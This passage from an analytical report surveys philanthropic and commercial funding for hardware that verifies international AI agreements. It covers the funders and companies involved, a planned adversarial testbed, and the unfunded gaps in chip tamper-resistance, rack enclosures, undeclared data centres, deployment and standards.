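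The funding gives a rough check on the IFP figure. At $200,000 per person per year, $6.7 million to $14.7 million pays for about 34 to 74 person-years. Spread over 2025 and 2026, that is 17 to 37 people at a time, or fewer if the grants also bought equipment. Adding Lucid's whole staff gives 32 to 52. This estimate omits policy researchers and staff at Nvidia and Anthropic, but it suggests that 50 is about right for engineers working mainly on verification.

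Few organisations have jobs for newcomers. *AViD Workshop 2026* named Amodo, Lucid and RAND as the places hiring people to build prototypes. It also listed an incubator run by Coefficient Giving for people who want to found or join organisations in the field, and a $10,000 honorarium from IFP for a winning proposal. IFP then helps the winner look for money and a team to carry out the proposal.

### One donor, two countries, early prototypes

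Tallinn provided $3.3 million of the $4.7 million, or 70%, but verification is a minor interest of his. He gave $19.86 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant round in the same half-year, according to the Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). If he lost interest in hardware, the firms would have to replace most of their publicly known donor income.

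If the inferred countries are right, about 69% of the FlexHEG round went to American recipients, 30% to Amodo in Britain, and the rest to Mila in Canada. No disclosed grant went to anyone in China, whose engineers would have to accept the devices under a treaty with the United States.

The split of funding by mechanism is harder to see because the Fund labelled its grants as general support. TamperSec is the only recipient known mainly for enclosures. Lucid's investment round was 28 times the size of its grant. Every product that customers already use comes from a company with commercial backing. None of the donor-funded devices in the table appears to have got beyond a laboratory test or a pilot.

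### Why location and attestation attract money

Both kinds of check now have buyers. A cloud company that must show an export official where its chips are can pay for a location check, and a hospital that wants its data kept private can pay for attestation. Longview Philanthropy noted in 2025 that American export rules already suggested ping times to nearby servers as a way to show compliance. The United States has since dropped the framework that contained those rules, but its licensing requirements for Southeast Asia create similar demand for location checks.

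A start-up can use the keys and attestation already in Nvidia's chips without designing hardware, while an enclosure firm has to buy servers, cut metal and solve a cooling problem before it has anything to sell.

The organisers of the AViD workshop also think current methods make it technically feasible to prove which model a company is running. AI companies want this for their own security, so investors can fund it without expecting a treaty.

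The drawback is that the customer has to trust the chipmaker's keys, which a rival government would not do. Most of this money does nothing to change that, but some of it helps indirectly. Lucid is using its position to build a testbed for treaty-style checks, the largest publicly described attempt to fill one of the gaps below.

### Hidden circuits

If one side's factories make the chips, the other side needs to know that the chips contain no hidden circuit that could falsify a report or leak secrets. In its call, Longview did not prioritise direct work on detecting or implanting such back doors, but it offered to fund surveys and position papers on the problem and its difficulty. That was a reasonable choice for a fund of at most $10 million, because imaging modern chips requires expensive equipment and specialists.

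Governments have come closer to funding a test that Chinese and American inspectors could both run and believe, but no one has funded one. DARPA's TRUST programme paid contractors to find altered circuits. OBSIDIA may receive up to $34 million for a non-invasive test, but the American government would own part of the company. ZeroRISC's investors are paying for open-source security technology, which outsiders can check for deliberate weaknesses more easily than a secret design, but an open design does not show what the factory made.

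Cankaya's draft design, in which each government relies on its own processors, would narrow this gap. Nobody would have to certify an Nvidia chip, though each government would still have to protect its own processors from sabotage in someone else's factory.

### Paying people to break things

Negotiators need to know how much it would cost a state to defeat a device, and how that cost changes as tools improve. Only repeated attacks by people independent of the maker can show this. Longview invited such work in 2025, by hired teams or through contests, and wanted the results to convince people without technical training. Which teams it paid, if any, is not public.

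Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid fits its equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, which continue to do ordinary work. The equipment has to support claims of three kinds: where the chips are, what they are being used for, and which model is loaded. It works roughly as follows:

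1. A module on each server starts before the host computer, checks the firmware and signs readings of the power supply.
2. Protected environments in the processors and GPUs attest to the software and the model.
3. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper limit what can leave the server and record measurements of the traffic without keeping its contents.
4. The operator submits a signed list of the jobs it has run.
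5. A separate computer in the cluster compares the list with all the other evidence and issues a signed receipt.

The institute's attackers write their own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. They will try to swap firmware chips, forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide data in network traffic and physically tamper with the equipment. Lucid and the institute agree on the publication rules before testing starts, and the results are published even if the equipment fails.

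This is much better than a firm testing its own product, but Lucid still chose the mechanisms and the claims. The project has an end date, and it doesn't cover TamperSec's enclosures or Amodo's taps. The equipment is also far from treaty use. Lucid itself states that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and it aims to estimate computation from power with an error of at most 10%. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, an operator who could hide work inside that margin would have 10,000 accelerators available for it. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month.

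The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets stricter conditions for an agreement that permits only inference. Its author would be confident that checks substantially slowed training only if at least one of these existed:

- proof that accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- recomputation that cuts the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%

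The author knew of no demonstration that reached any of them. Cankaya estimated 0.1 hidden bits per token for ordinary recomputation, about 0.6% of the maximum of 17. If the essay measures capacity the same way, that is about sixty times too much.

Amodo has published a progress report on verification methods that rely on recomputation. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo found good progress on the algorithms but rated the security of the recomputing servers, tap installation, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Attack tests of recomputation had not started. Amodo's ratings are not neutral, because it is a builder and would benefit from more funding in these areas. However, Lucid accepts them even though it has a competing product.

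Attackers also need somewhere to work. Lucid Computing offers researchers free space in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results, according to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*. The space has one cabinet, and Lucid does not guarantee any GPUs. NVIDIA has promised British researchers cloud computing, but it reserves this for work on AI agents, so it would not help. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, adds that nothing had yet been agreed.

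### Sealed racks with liquid cooling

Nvidia now sells its leading accelerators in racks of 72 that share liquid cooling and fast internal links. A treaty would have to cover these racks because the largest models will train on them. An enclosure made for a single air-cooled server would not fit them.

Longview has at least tried to fund this work. It asked applicants to determine whether to seal the chip, the circuit board, the tray or the whole rack, and to propose solutions for both air and liquid cooling. The main evidence that the work remains undone is the price of the hardware. IFP estimates that rack-scale systems cost over $3 million, and TamperSec's whole grant was about 15% of that. A firm could sensibly start by testing cooling and tamper sensors on a dummy rack full of heaters, but that wouldn't show whether the enclosure interrupts training or how technicians would replace a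 failed GPU.

Amodo's pilot uses a rack of H200s and Lucid's uses H100 servers, both from an older generation. No published project appears to include a liquid-cooled rack.

### Data centres nobody declared

The devices in the table can help only with buildings that inspectors know about. Neither donor call covered ways to find unknown buildings. IFP leaves the search to intelligence agencies and compares it to the way they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

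This gap differs from the others because the agencies' budgets are secret. IFP wants them to prioritize the search, which suggests it thinks they do too little, but outsiders can't tell whether that is true. A public version of the search clearly lacks money. Without one, an international inspectorate would depend on what Washington or Beijing chose to share. The public database of news, patents and chip shipments that Krawec rated as feasible would cost far less than a satellite.

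### Chips from other makers

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and China is ordering few of Nvidia's H200s while it develops its own chips. If inspectors could check only Nvidia hardware, an agreement would leave out many of the chips each side worries about most.

Almost all the published work is nevertheless on Nvidia hardware. Longview wanted enclosures for "leading Nvidia GPUs" and strongly preferred that licensing designs run on current Nvidia chips. Gargiulo and Kulp measured an H200, Lucid and Amodo are testing Nvidia servers, and FlashProve ran on an H100. No disclosed grant mentions another maker's accelerator. Donors who wanted something in use within five years had good reason to start with the market leader, and researchers can buy Nvidia chips easily.

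Network taps and building electricity meters should transfer best to other chips, because they measure traffic and electricity regardless of who made the chip. A power classifier would need new recordings, because each kind of chip draws power in a different pattern. Repeating Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment on a different accelerator would take one server and a few months of work, and would cost perhaps half a million dollars. This is probably the cheapest gap to close for American chips. For Chinese chips, export rules and the makers' reluctance may be bigger obstacles than money.

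### After the prototype

The donors' calls for proposals cover work only up to a working prototype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted technology readiness level 7 at most, and ARIA has the same target for Scaling Trust. A treaty would also need factories that both sides could watch, technicians to install the devices, a procedure for handling dozens of repairs a day at each large site, and trained inspectors.

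Donors could not pay for this, so a government or the chips' owner would have to. Petrie and Aarne put the overhead of a guarantee processor at about 5% of a chip's cost, or about $1,500 for a $30,000 accelerator. Equipping a single site of 100,000 accelerators would therefore cost about $150 million, more than thirty times the disclosed donor money.

Planning the work would cost much less, but that is mostly missing too. Lucid intends to publish instructions for installing its devices and checking that nobody has bypassed them. It considers the number of devices and the checks on their installation the hardest part of scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand accelerators, and calls the problem unsolved. IFP's fully verifiable data centre would provide the missing experience, but the consortium that would build it does not exist.

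### Standards

Two governments have to agree on what counts as evidence before they can exchange it. If an American operator's job list records a training run by its number of operations, but a Chinese inspector's software requires a hash of the model, the inspector can't check anything.

Standards work is better funded than one might expect. Earendil's Standards Infrastructure Project received $564,000, or 14% of the FlexHEG round, although the main technical papers do not appear to cite any specification from it. Lucid plans to publish formats for its job lists and receipts. The American FIPS 140-3 standard gives enclosure makers a starting point, though Longview expects AI accelerators to need new research beyond it.

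No one funds a forum for writing these documents jointly. A vendor's format may favour its own product, and no Chinese laboratory helps write any of the documents. Paying for Chinese engineers to attend a working group would cost little, but an American donor might need legal advice first.

### Whether the gaps are a mistake

A donor could have good reasons not to fund some of this work. No treaty exists, so nobody can specify the device needed to verify one. Some of the tools that Amodo and Lucid are developing work for only one claim, so Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most. An inspection system built for a ban on training would be largely wasted if governments agreed to a cap instead. The hardware also becomes outdated, and an enclosure that fits today's racks may not fit those sold in three years.

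Inspectors and satellites might also be enough to verify an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four routes to verification, and two of them, human-led audits and whistleblower protection, need no new devices. Four of the eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include neither on-chip nor off-chip devices.

How well satellite monitoring works depends on the size of the run governments want to prevent. A run on 100,000 GPUs draws well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Shavit's 314 H100s fit in about 40 servers that draw roughly 0.4 megawatts, and from above their building would look like any other. Satellites also can't distinguish permitted from forbidden work in a known data centre. Without verification devices, governments would have to close the building or give inspectors very intrusive access.

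Ben Harack and colleagues reply, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that investment in verification now affects which agreements are politically possible later. IFP similarly argues that governments often would not sign nuclear arms control agreements until they could verify them. Developing the technology doesn't guarantee an agreement, since governments lost interest in the Trilateral Initiative even though its instruments were close to ready. But waiting for a treaty before starting would cause delays. Scher (2025) and a colleague at MIRI thought that even a simple location device might take two to three years to develop and install, and AI companies would keep training larger models in the meantime.

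The case for waiting is good for factories, trained inspectors and mass production, because they all depend on a specification, and a government that had just signed a treaty would have the money and the reason to pay for them. The case is weaker for attack testing and for measurements on other makers' chips, because negotiators need those results to decide how strict a limit they can enforce, and the results would be useful under almost any agreement. Back doors fall in between, because designs like Cankaya's may reduce the problem before anyone has to solve it.

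Attack testing is also affordable. Five specialists working for three years would cost about $3 million in wages, roughly the price of one rack and less than a quarter of what investors put into Lucid. Longview's 2025 budget could have covered such a team, so one may already be working under a confidential grant. If so, negotiators will need it to publish at least the cost of each successful attack.
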